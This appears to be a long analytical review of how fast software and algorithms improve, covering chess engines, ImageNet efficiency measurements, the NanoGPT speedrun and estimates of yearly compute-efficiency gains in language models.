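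There is reasonable evidence that research effort mattered for Stockfish, because a version of the model in which effort has no effect fits the data significantly worse (p = 0.004). But when Erdil and colleagues ran the same test on Bloom and colleagues' data for the whole American economy, they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Researcher numbers and productivity both rise so smoothly that 66 years of data hold about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would.

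Moore's Law is an even harder case, because Bloom and colleagues assumed constant growth of 35% a year. Research effort rose 18-fold in their data, but because the pace of progress doesn't vary, the data can't show what the extra effort achieved.

One weakness of the Stockfish estimate is that effort may respond to progress. If a promising new method attracts volunteers who donate more computers, tests and progress rise together. The estimated effect of effort is then too high, because it includes gains that would have come anyway. The estimate can also be too low, if developers test more when improvements get harder to find. The usual remedy is to find something that changes effort but has no other influence on progress, such as a power cut that takes a donor's machines offline. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a measure and found none they trusted.

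The count of tests also leaves out work done elsewhere, such as the shogi programming and the Leela data behind Stockfish's neural network, which contributed to the largest jump in the series.

I would worry more about the conversion from Elo to compute than about the statistics. Erdil and colleagues used a fixed rate that works out at 99 rating points per doubling of compute. If a doubling were worth half as many points, the same ratings would correspond to twice as many doublings, and r would be 1.65.

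The measured rate has also changed over time. On the Stockfish team's ratings, hippke's comparison of versions 3 and 13 implies about 126 points per doubling, while the one-minute matches between versions 14 and 17 imply about 41. A fixed rate therefore probably overstates early gains and understates recent ones, which makes progress appear to slow more than it did and pushes the estimate of r down. The standard error of 0.15 does not cover this uncertainty.

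### Four fields with one growth rate each

For SAT solvers, linear programming, image recognition and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate per field. They measured research effort by counting the people publishing on each subject. Since one number can't determine several unknowns, they started with a wide range of plausible values for r, from 0.03 to 37, and used the growth rate to narrow it.

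| Field | Doubling time of efficiency | Implied doubling time of authors | Median estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 9 months | 13 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 18 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 8.3 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Allowing for research effort changes how the fields rank. Image recognition improved far faster per year than SAT solvers, but its research community also grew far faster, so image recognition gained less from each doubling of effort.

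The SAT figure is the least reliable, because Erdil and colleagues inferred its two-year doubling time rather than measuring solver speed. They combined the two-year doubling of Moore's Law with the time-leap experiment's finding that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. Using the figure to show that software keeps up with Moore's Law would therefore be circular.

The other three medians are not much more reliable. They are fairly close to what simply dividing the growth rates would give, and in chess, the only field with enough data to check, division gave an answer almost three times too high. There is no reason to expect exactly the same error in the other fields, but one that large would put all three medians below 1. Epoch AI also warns that the threshold of 1 does not strictly apply to the reinforcement learning and image recognition figures, because neither measures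 the efficiency of a running program. The first measures how much practice a system needs, and the second measures the compute used in training.

Author counts are also a poor measure of effort in AI because ideas move between fields. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and which came in large part from work on image recognition. Counting only language researchers leaves out that work, while counting all AI researchers includes many people whose work never helped language models.

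They also leave out the compute that researchers use for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring growth in effort as an average of the growth in staff and in research computing, weighted by what labs spend on each. In the estimates it collects, staff at leading labs grew two- to threefold a year, the stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year, and salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. On those figures, effort roughly triples every year. The paper's estimates of efficiency growth for the largest models range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, which would put r between 0.8 and 2.1.

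Those values assume that compute keeps growing along with staff. If AI systems replaced the researchers while the number of chips stayed fixed, only labour would grow, and it makes up a third of the effort. Under the simplest assumption about how labour and compute combine, the returns would then fall by two-thirds, to between 0.3 and 0.7. The fall would be larger if researchers can do little without more compute, and smaller if they can easily make up for a lack of it. Cunningham and colleagues describe the one attempt to estimate this as inconclusive.

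Their own rough calculation uses a different threshold, in which progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents arrived, and that this effect is growing.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) shows how much these estimates depend on judgement. It starts from the image recognition estimate of 1.4 and raises it to about 4, because better training also makes systems more capable and later refinements add further gains. It then lowers the figure to 1.2, partly because researchers may have found easy gains whenever bigger machines arrived, which they could not do with a fixed stock of chips. Its final range is 0.4 to 3.6. The adjustments are much larger than the gap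 between the starting estimate and 1, so they determine the result.

The equation may fail at the speeds that interest forecasters. It sets no limit on how much work can happen at once, so with enough researchers it predicts almost any amount of progress in five minutes. Real experiments take time, and some have to wait for the results of others. Nobody has observed a field whose effort grew a thousandfold in a year or two. Randomised trials could help more than further analysis of old records. For instance, a lab could assign its teams different compute budgets at random and compare their progress. This would show how much compute limits progress, because the differences in budget could not be a response to earlier success.

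### Whether chess is a fair sample

Forecasters already use chess as evidence about AI. *GATE*, a 2025 model of how AI could automate the economy, sets its default returns to software research at 1.25 based on Erdil and colleagues' results, and names chess and computer vision as examples. Epoch AI gives Stockfish more weight than the other four fields because the Stockfish data are the best, and treats the result as weak evidence against runaway progress.

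Commenters on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* doubted that the chess result generalises. One argued that Christiano had introduced a selection effect by picking chess for its long and consistent record. A long record means that researchers were slow to solve the problem, and a consistent one means that no single breakthrough transformed it. The commenter wrote that for some other problems one paper may cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude, while others have seen almost no progress except from hardware. The chess result would therefore be useless, in the commenter's view, without a reason to place AI near chess on that spectrum.

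Christiano partly agreed, accepting that progress on board games began early because they offered programmers something obvious to try. But he thought chess was unusual mainly in having a single, stable measure of performance, which makes the data cleaner without making chess less relevant. He also knew of very few sudden leaps on problems people already cared about, since big breakthroughs tend to come before a problem matters to anyone.

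That last reply is too strong. Programmers had worked on Go for more than three decades before Monte Carlo tree search, and for another ten years before AlphaGo. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026 was another leap on a problem that theorists had long cared about. The selection objection is right that a field chosen for its smooth record cannot show that software usually improves smoothly. It has less force against the estimate of r, which depends on how progress varied with effort.

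The same commenter described chess progress as a pile of narrow tricks, such as compact ways to store a position and tables of openings and endings, with no fundamental insight among them. Christiano replied that machine learning is also "a slow accumulation of little tricks". The rate at which such tricks become harder to find might carry over from chess to machine learning, even though the tricks themselves don't.

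His broader case rests on comparing several fields. If doubling the research doubled performance in a few unlike fields, he would expect something similar for neural networks. If such returns were rare, he would distrust them in neural networks too, even after seeing them hold for a while. The evidence for a shared pattern of returns is mixed. The five fields do not share a value of r, since the range for Stockfish ends at about 1.1 and the range for SAT solvers begins at 1.3, though the SAT figure is weak. There is better evidence that improvements get harder to find. They clearly did in Stockfish, where β is seven standard errors above zero, and Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in chips, most crops and medicine. The other four software fields provide no evidence on this, because the analysis allowed only positive values of β.

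The hardest doubt about generalising from chess concerns neural networks. The commenter who credited the strength of Go engines to new hardware concluded that comparing chess engines could not forecast the impact of AI without also considering how networks are trained. Christiano acknowledged that better network designs and training methods differ from better tree search, but said he had seen no evidence that the returns to research in the two areas were unrelated.

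Stockfish's record gives some support to the doubters. The neural network added in 2020 caused a jump so large that Erdil and colleagues' fitted model seldom produces one like it in simulations, even though they chose a form of the model that allows jumps. When they fitted it only to data from before the jump, the fit implied that progress was almost perfectly gradual. A forecaster in 2019 who had this record, the best of software progress in any field, would have seen no sign that a method from another game was about to change the trend.

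## Measuring a neural network against a fixed target

Chess researchers can slow a new engine down until it plays only as well as an old one. The equivalent for neural networks is to train a newer design only until it matches an older one, then count the compute used. Researchers choose a dataset and a target score, find the least training compute needed to reach that score with each year's methods, and calculate how fast that amount fell.

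### AlexNet's accuracy for less compute

The best-known measurement of this kind comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. It starts from AlexNet, the network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet labels photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1.28 million training images. Hernandez and Brown set the target at 79.1% accuracy, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. They compared AlexNet with 15 later designs, mostly by retraining public copies.

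Training compute is proportional to the number of passes through the training images, multiplied by the operations needed to process one image:

AlexNet (2012): 90 passes × 0.77 billion operations = 69.3 billion

EfficientNet-b0 (2019): 4 passes × 0.39 billion operations = 1.56 billion

The ratio is 44. Most of the saving came from faster learning, since the number of passes fell 22-fold while the work per image only halved. Hernandez and Brown reported this as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months over seven years. (Exactly seven years would give 15.4 months, and the six years listed in their table would give 13.)

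"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" reports that most researchers found the gains surprisingly large and regular. The gains seem less regular than that. GoogLeNet brought a 4.3-fold gain in 2014, and no other design tested beat it until MobileNet in 2017. The remaining tenfold gain came between 2017 and 2019. Some famous designs did badly on this measure. ResNet-50, which is much more accurate than AlexNet when fully trained, needed almost half of AlexNet's compute to reach AlexNet's level, and VGG-11 needed 38% more than AlexNet.

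The result also depends on details of training. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 passes and gained only 0.3 points in the remaining 28. If its designers had stopped at 62, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The learning rate, which sets how much the network changes at each step, mattered even more. With the standard schedule, many newer designs reached the target on exactly the 31st pass, when the rate dropped tenfold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every design except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. That is one or two doublings, out of about 5.5 in the whole record. But only AlexNet had been heavily tuned for this level of accuracy, so more tuning would have improved the newer designs further.

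### Why the 44 does not include the 11

Moore's Law, at one doubling every two years, gives an 11-fold improvement over the same seven years. This multiplies the 44-fold gain from software, because the 44 measures the reduction in operations needed, while faster chips make each operation cheaper. Training to AlexNet's level would therefore have become about 480 times cheaper by 2019. Some readers mistakenly take the 44 as the total gain and divide it by 11, which leaves only a factor of four for software.

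Counting operations leaves out gains from software that makes better use of a chip. In less than a year, entrants in DawnBench, a training contest, cut the cost of reaching ResNet-50's accuracy by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60. The number of operations needed for the same accuracy fell only tenfold in four years. Cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips probably account for much of the difference.

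Hernandez and Brown also multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in the compute used for the largest training runs, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute since 2012. This estimate is speculative, as they said, because it applies an efficiency gain measured on small image networks to the largest systems in other fields.

### Faster gains over shorter periods

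The same method produced much shorter doubling times for translation and games.

| Target | Compute-equivalent gain | Period | Reported doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AlexNet's level | 44-fold | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50's level | 10-fold | 4 years | 17 months |
| English–French translation, Seq2Seq's level | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation, GNMT's level | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
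| Go, AlphaGo Zero's level | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2, OpenAI Five's level | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

Both translation figures come from one new design, the Transformer, which most language models now use, so they measure a single jump rather than a rate. The Go figure and the figure for Dota 2, a team video game, each come from a research group reducing the compute needed to train its own system. The Dota comparison is especially weak because the game's publisher kept changing the rules during the original ten months of training, while the second run had to learn only the final version.

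OpenAI compared this pattern to a two-stage cycle in chipmaking, in which a lab first spends heavily to reach a new capability and refinements then make it cheap. If that is right, measurements that start just after a breakthrough will usually show fast progress.

### Fitting one equation to many networks

Another approach is to skip the retraining and look for a pattern in published results. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted an equation to the accuracy, compute, data and year of roughly a hundred ImageNet models. Without its error term, the equation is

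P = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

P is the share of test images that the network labels correctly on its first guess. The equation expresses compute and data as multiples of the amounts AlexNet used. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The equation multiplies two such numbers, so a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy.

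In the fitted equation, one year of better methods adds 0.159 to C, and doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. A year of better methods therefore equals about 1.5 doublings of compute, or one doubling about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many random resamples of the data and reported an average doubling time of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

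That interval is too wide for long forecasts. Over a decade, the slow end gives a 26-fold gain and the fast end about 15 billion-fold. The equation also assumes that methods improve at a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their data are too poor to show whether the pace was constant, so the nine-month figure isn't evidence of steady progress.

They divided the gains in accuracy among algorithms, compute and data by changing one at a time, in all six possible orders, and averaging the results. This extends the equal split of the joint part, discussed in the Rebel and Stockfish comparison, to three causes. Epoch AI summarises the result as about 45% from compute, 45% from algorithms and 10% from data. The shares depend on the period, though. Better algorithms account for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but only 25% from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later model trained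 with far more compute and data.

### When the choice of target changes the answer

Erdil and Besiroglu criticised the earlier AlexNet measurement for relying on a single target. The middle column below shows their estimates of how quickly the required compute halves at each of five levels of first-guess accuracy. The last column uses their fitted equation to estimate how much compute the methods of 2012 would have needed to reach each level with the usual ImageNet data.

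| Target accuracy | Time for required compute to halve | Compute needed with 2012 methods, relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 0.8 times |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 53 times |
| 80% | 6.7 months | about 100,000 times |
| 84% | 5.4 months | about 450 million times |
| 88% | 0.7 months | no amount is enough |

The last row follows from the form of the equation. With AlexNet's data and the methods of 2012, σ(D) is 0.856, so accuracy can't exceed 85.6% however much compute the developer uses. As the target approaches that ceiling, the compute saved by newer methods grows without limit. The exact figures are unreliable because they extrapolate the equation far beyond its data, but the savings will grow in this way whenever the older method has a ceiling.

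The halving time varies more than elevenfold across the five targets, but almost all of that variation comes from the last target. As the target rises from 60% to 84%, the halving time falls by less than a third. Hernandez and Brown similarly found almost the same doubling time at AlexNet's level as at ResNet-50's. A researcher can therefore get a fairly stable estimate by choosing a target well below the best current result.

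Erdil and Besiroglu also suggested that the easy target was one reason for the slower 16-month figure. But the 7.7 months in their own table for a target of 60%, slightly below AlexNet's first-guess accuracy, is evidence against this. Differences in procedure are a likelier explanation. For example, Hernandez and Brown's copy of AlexNet had a better starting point for training than the original, which would make later progress look smaller. The two estimates don't really conflict, because 16 months is well inside the interval of 4 to 25 months.

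### Modern methods on a network from 1989

Very few tests of neural networks cover several decades. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The network had 9,760 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on 7,291 tiny images. Training took three days on a 1989 workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

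The original images appear to be lost, so he made substitutes by shrinking digits from MNIST, a later collection. His copy of the network misread 82 of 2,007 test images, compared with 102 in the original paper. He then added modern methods without collecting more images or enlarging the network. A different way of scoring errors during training raised the number of mistakes to 87, but a newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, reduced it to 72. Training on slightly shifted copies of the images cut it to 43. He then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and used a simpler function inside each artificial neuron. These changes reduced the number of mistakes to 32, 61% fewer than the 82 his copy first made.

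This improvement took extra compute, although Erdil and Besiroglu cite it as one that needed no extra compute or data. The new methods needed 80 passes through the images instead of 23, and training took almost four times as long. Karpathy found that extra passes alone made little difference, so most of the improvement came from the methods. They also worked about as well with seven times as many images, cutting mistakes by 56%, from 54 to 24.

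The experiment measures errors, so it doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain, and the 1989 design might never get down to 32 mistakes with any amount of compute. The experiment probably also understates how much researchers learned in 33 years. Many later inventions, such as residual connections, help mainly in much larger networks, and a miniature version of a modern image Transformer did worse than the old type of network. Karpathy concluded that if he had travelled back to 1989, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

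### The NanoGPT speedrun

The opposite approach is to fix the hardware and let anyone compete. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) does this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target is a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts each next token, which is a word or part of a word. A loss of 3.28 means the model gives the correct token a typical probability of e^(−3.28), or about 3.8%. Entrants may change almost anything except the stream of training and test text, and they must run their program enough times to show that it reliably reaches the target.

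The record started at 45 minutes in May 2024, with Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. On 28 October 2026, Herman Brunborg cut it from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. The total speed-up is about 400-fold in 29 months, or a doubling every 3.4 months on average, but the pace varied widely.

| Period | Record at start and end | Approximate doubling time |
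|---|---|---|
| May 2024 – January 2025 | 45 minutes to 3 minutes | 2 months |
| February – July 2025 | 180 to 174 seconds | 9 years |
| July 2025 – March 2026 | 174 to 86 seconds | 8 months |
| March – October 2026 | 86 to 6.7 seconds | 2 months |

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the record as stuck near three minutes, after contestants had applied a long list of optimisations, until it began to fall again in July 2025. The doubling time varied about fiftyfold, far more than in any of the historical data on hardware. Some of this variation may come from changes in how many people were competing, but nobody has separated that effect from the difficulty of finding improvements.

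The largest single gains were

| Main change | Date | Record before and after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints from a table of repeated text | October 2026 | 39.9 to 6.7 seconds | 5.95-fold |
| Bundle including cheaper early training and 8-bit arithmetic | 2026 | 67.6 to 39.9 seconds | 1.69-fold |
| Several modern network components | October 2024 | 22.3 to 15.2 minutes | 1.47-fold |
| Tuned learning rate and better encoding of word positions | June 2024 | 45 to 31.4 minutes | 1.43-fold |
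| FlexAttention, a faster way to relate distant words | November 2024 | 7.2 to 5.0 minutes | 1.43-fold |

Most of the other gains since January 2025 were below 5%. Brunborg (*N-gram hinted language modeling*, 2026) points out that his single improvement was larger than all the earlier ones since the start of 2025 combined. His program uses the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table lists which tokens most often follow a given sequence. The network receives these tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

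This works because web text is repetitive. The test set includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear only one to five times in the 37 billion tokens. Without hints, a model's loss on a few such passages is 3.4 to 4.6, so it typically gives the right token a probability of 1 to 3%. Hints raise this to between 83 and 97%. Most of the total gain comes from more ordinary repetition, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

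### Catching up or moving forward

The speedrun's pace doesn't measure the pace of AI research, mainly because the speedrun started from an outdated design. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 records, which cut the time 31-fold in the two years to March 2026. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speed-up. Ideas they adapted gave a further 3.0-fold speed-up, and ideas they invented gave only a further 1.6-fold. So contestants spent a large part of those two years applying what other researchers already knew.

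METR cites two analyses, by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach, that avoid some of this problem by starting from the original 2019 training run. Both found that the operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, so efficiency doubled every 16 to 18 months. That is close to the AlexNet figure, but two similar numbers from different periods and tasks are weak evidence of a common law. Both analyses predate Brunborg's record.

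Measured progress toward GPT-2 also depends on the unit. Whitfill's total speed-up of 707-fold on fixed hardware also counts software that gets more operations per second out of a chip. The cost in dollars includes better hardware too. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that reaching GPT-2's level cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a fall of about 2.5-fold a year. A forecaster who uses one of these figures without checking its unit could easily count hardware improvements twice.

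### Tuning to the target

A public target encourages people to improve the score in ways that may not help elsewhere. Brunborg's list of records includes a change that rules out impossible continuations only during testing, and another that adjusts a limit to match the documents in FineWeb. His own method is more useful than these changes, because predicting repeated text is part of predicting text. But larger models train on far more data and can memorise more of the repeated passages without hints, so the hints would probably save a smaller share of their compute.

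Jordan accepts that some speedrun methods are unlikely to work at larger scales. To test this, he scaled up the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters, and it matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning for $233 instead of $576. This cut the cost by a factor of 2.5, whereas on the small model the same version was about 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the starting point, so some of the gain was lost at the larger scale, but clearly not all of it. METR notes that Muon, an optimiser invented for the speedrun, later helped train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

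Competitors also have a reason to move work into untimed stages. In early 2025, preparing the code took about five minutes that didn't count towards the record. Jordan banned one setting that saved about three seconds of timed training but added 25 minutes of untimed preparation. Similarly, the 44-fold gain in the AlexNet comparison covers only the final training run, not the automated search that helped EfficientNet's designers find its structure.

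Strict rules prevent some of this, but they also exclude real progress. One entrant reached the speedrun's target in 2.77 minutes, faster than the record at the time, by splitting text into tokens more efficiently, but the rules don't allow changes to the tokens. Better training data is excluded for the same reason, although it counts as software progress.

### What happens when a target wears out

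Hernandez and Brown observed that AI systems were reaching human-level scores on new benchmarks ever more quickly. This took 15 years for MNIST's handwritten digits, seven for ImageNet and nine months for GLUE, a set of language tasks. An advantage of Hernandez and Brown's method is that researchers can still measure the compute needed to reach a score that nearly every system passes, but people gradually lose interest in reducing that compute. The remaining gains may also depend on details that hardly mattered before, since saving a third of a second in a 6.7-second run is a 5% improvement.

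Measuring against a fixed target also leaves out the work that first made the task possible. The AlexNet record starts with AlexNet, so it excludes the advance that made AlexNet famous. Hernandez and Brown thought their method probably underestimated progress for this reason. They guessed, for example, that a 2013 system for playing Atari games might have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to match it at Go. Nobody could have checked this by experiment, because the training run would have cost too much. Later analysts have tried to estimate such savings in compute for language models by fitting equations to data from many models.

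None of these records is both long and detailed. The ImageNet measurement covers seven years and the speedrun less than two and a half, while Karpathy's experiment covers 33 years but includes only two points in time. Effort also grew rapidly during the ImageNet years, with private investment in AI startups rising from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. Joining several short records would not solve the problem, because each new target usually begins with a system that has just achieved something new and has plenty of room for refinement. The combined record would keep returning to the period when savings are easiest to find.

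## Estimating a yearly rate for language models

Retraining large language models with the methods of each past year, as Hernandez and Brown did for small image networks, would cost far too much. Analysts instead collect data on models that developers have already released, estimate how much of the improvement extra compute can explain, and credit the rest to software. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that more workers and machines don't explain. In both methods, an error about the inputs carries over into the result. If analysts overestimate the effect of compute, for example, they will underestimate software progress.

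Researchers use two main methods. One is to fit an equation that predicts a model's performance from its compute and release date, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image recognition. The other is to choose a level of ability, record the least training compute any model has needed to reach it so far, and measure how fast that amount falls. The first method depends on the equation having the right form. The second requires fewer assumptions but often relies on only a handful of models.

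### A halving every eight months

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the first large estimate by fitting an equation. They collected results for more than 400 language models and used the 231, dating from 2012 to 2023, that had enough information. They measured performance by the loss on text from Wikipedia and from Penn Treebank, an older collection. The estimate therefore covers pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not anything developers do to the model afterwards.

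Their equation extends a known rule for how loss falls as models and datasets grow:

L = L₀ + (a / N^p) × e^(−ut) + (b / D^q) × e^(−vt)

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. L₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, and a and b are constants. The exponents p and q describe how much extra parameters and data help. The rates u and v describe how much better methods lower the loss each year when N and D stay the same. A year of better methods is therefore worth multiplying the parameters by e^(u/p) and the data by e^(v/q). Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two gains multiply:

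yearly gain in efficiency = e^(u/p + v/q)

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, usually rounded to three, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of two- to sixfold. Ho later recalculated the interval with updated data. His 2026 guide for Epoch AI keeps the same central estimate but widens the interval to 1.5- to 64-fold a year, or a doubling of efficiency every two to 20 months.

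Like Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, this one assumes a constant rate. To partly check that assumption, Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change once, at the start of a chosen year. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, but only slightly faster after most other dates they tried. They estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), equal to nearly two years of average progress.

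### Where the 22,000-fold total comes from

Ho and colleagues also calculated that better software had done as much for performance as 22,000 times more compute. This total covers 2014 to 2023, not the whole period since 2012, because the earliest model whose training compute they knew dates from 2014. Over nine years, or 108 months, it implies

T = 108 / log₂(22,000) = 108 / 14.4 ≈ 7.5 months

or a threefold gain each year. This is slightly faster than the headline rate, and the difference adds up: a halving every 8.4 months would give only about 7,400-fold in nine years. The total appears to come from the ten best versions of the equation taken together, whose median halving time was 7.8 months. If the 22,000-fold gain had taken the full eleven years from 2012, the yearly rate would be only 2.5-fold.

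The 22,000-fold total comes from compounding a yearly rate, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues advise caution for this reason, and because some innovations help more at large scales than at small ones. They estimate that training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, which is 20 doublings, compared with 14 from software.

### Developers with different methods

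The equation treats all developers as equally skilled at any date, but some have better methods than others. A developer's skill may also be related to how much compute it uses. Whitfill (2025) showed in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that such a relationship could bias the result in either direction.

If the developers with the biggest budgets also have the best methods, the equation attributes their models' whole advantage to compute and data, even though part of it comes from the methods. It then overestimates the effect of compute and underestimates the improvement in software, so the true rate is higher than three. The estimate of three is too high only if developers with weaker methods use more compute to make up for them. In Whitfill's example, Anthropic can beat its competitor xAI with a modest amount of data, so it has no reason to use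 more.

Some evidence supports the second case. In experiments that keep the methods fixed, the exponent q is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The yearly gain depends on v divided by q, so using the experimental value would cut the growth rate to about a ninth. If this correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would rise from 8.4 months to 6.3 years, which is a gain of 12% a year. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own paper.

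A ninefold correction is probably too large to take at face value. Whitfill calls it a first pass because the experiments and the historical data differ in many other ways, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data. The calculation also replaces q but not v, although the same bias would distort both. In Whitfill's simulations, even moderate bias distorted the estimate. When the true rate of progress was 45% a year, the method found 16.5% if the correlation between skill and data was 0.5, and 93% if it was −0.5.

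One remedy is to estimate each developer's skill separately. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson did this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). They used the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Methods shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold between the first part of this period and the last. The midpoints of the two parts are about 20 months apart, so the yearly gain is about 3.5-fold, close to the earlier estimate.

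Their detailed results look much less like a steady trend. The whole gain had appeared by the middle part of the period, October 2023 to June 2024. When Mertens and colleagues used only the 122 models from major developers, the total gain was about 2.2-fold and statistically indistinguishable from no gain. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and this may explain why they found no later gains.

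Efficiency also varies among models from the same developer. After allowing for the developer and the date, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. An analyst who compares two individual models can easily mistake this variation for years of progress.

### From predicting text to solving problems

Newer estimates mostly use benchmark scores, which reflect post-training as well. This is the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Since no single benchmark lasts long enough, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them into one scale. They gave each of 179 models an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty, and chose the values that best reproduced 1,324 published scores. They then related ability to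 training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family. Models in one generation share the same methods, so differences between them should come from compute. This largely avoids Whitfill's problem. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of

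e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 per year

The estimate's weak point is k, because small changes in it greatly change the result. The first two Llama generations give yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Allowing for the error in each, the yearly gain could be anywhere from none to 50-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues found no clear reason why Llama 3.1 differs so much.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizons instead of a combined score. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. They assumed that the horizon depends only on effective compute. If γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows for each 1% of extra compute, then

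growth in efficiency = (growth in horizon / γ) − growth in compute

The study estimated γ from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year. Ho's guide lists the study's estimate as threefold, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40. The result again depends on estimating the value of compute from a few model families.

### Lines through the cheapest models

The second method produces the highest estimates. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied it to models from 2023 to 2025 (*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, 2025). He measured ability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, at five-point intervals, he selected the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute.

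| Score reached | Models on the line | Period | Fall in compute, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 16-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2-fold |

The median over all the scores Scher could measure is 16-fold a year. His weighted average, which favors the lines he trusted more, is 57-fold, but it falls to about 25-fold without the line for a score of 45. That line starts with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less compute. Scher accepts that methods had not improved that much in a week.

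A commenter argued that such starting points distort the results, because xAI had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher repeated the analysis without Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The weighted average fell to 44-fold, while the median, which is the better summary, stayed at 16. Scher's overall estimate, which also takes other studies into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

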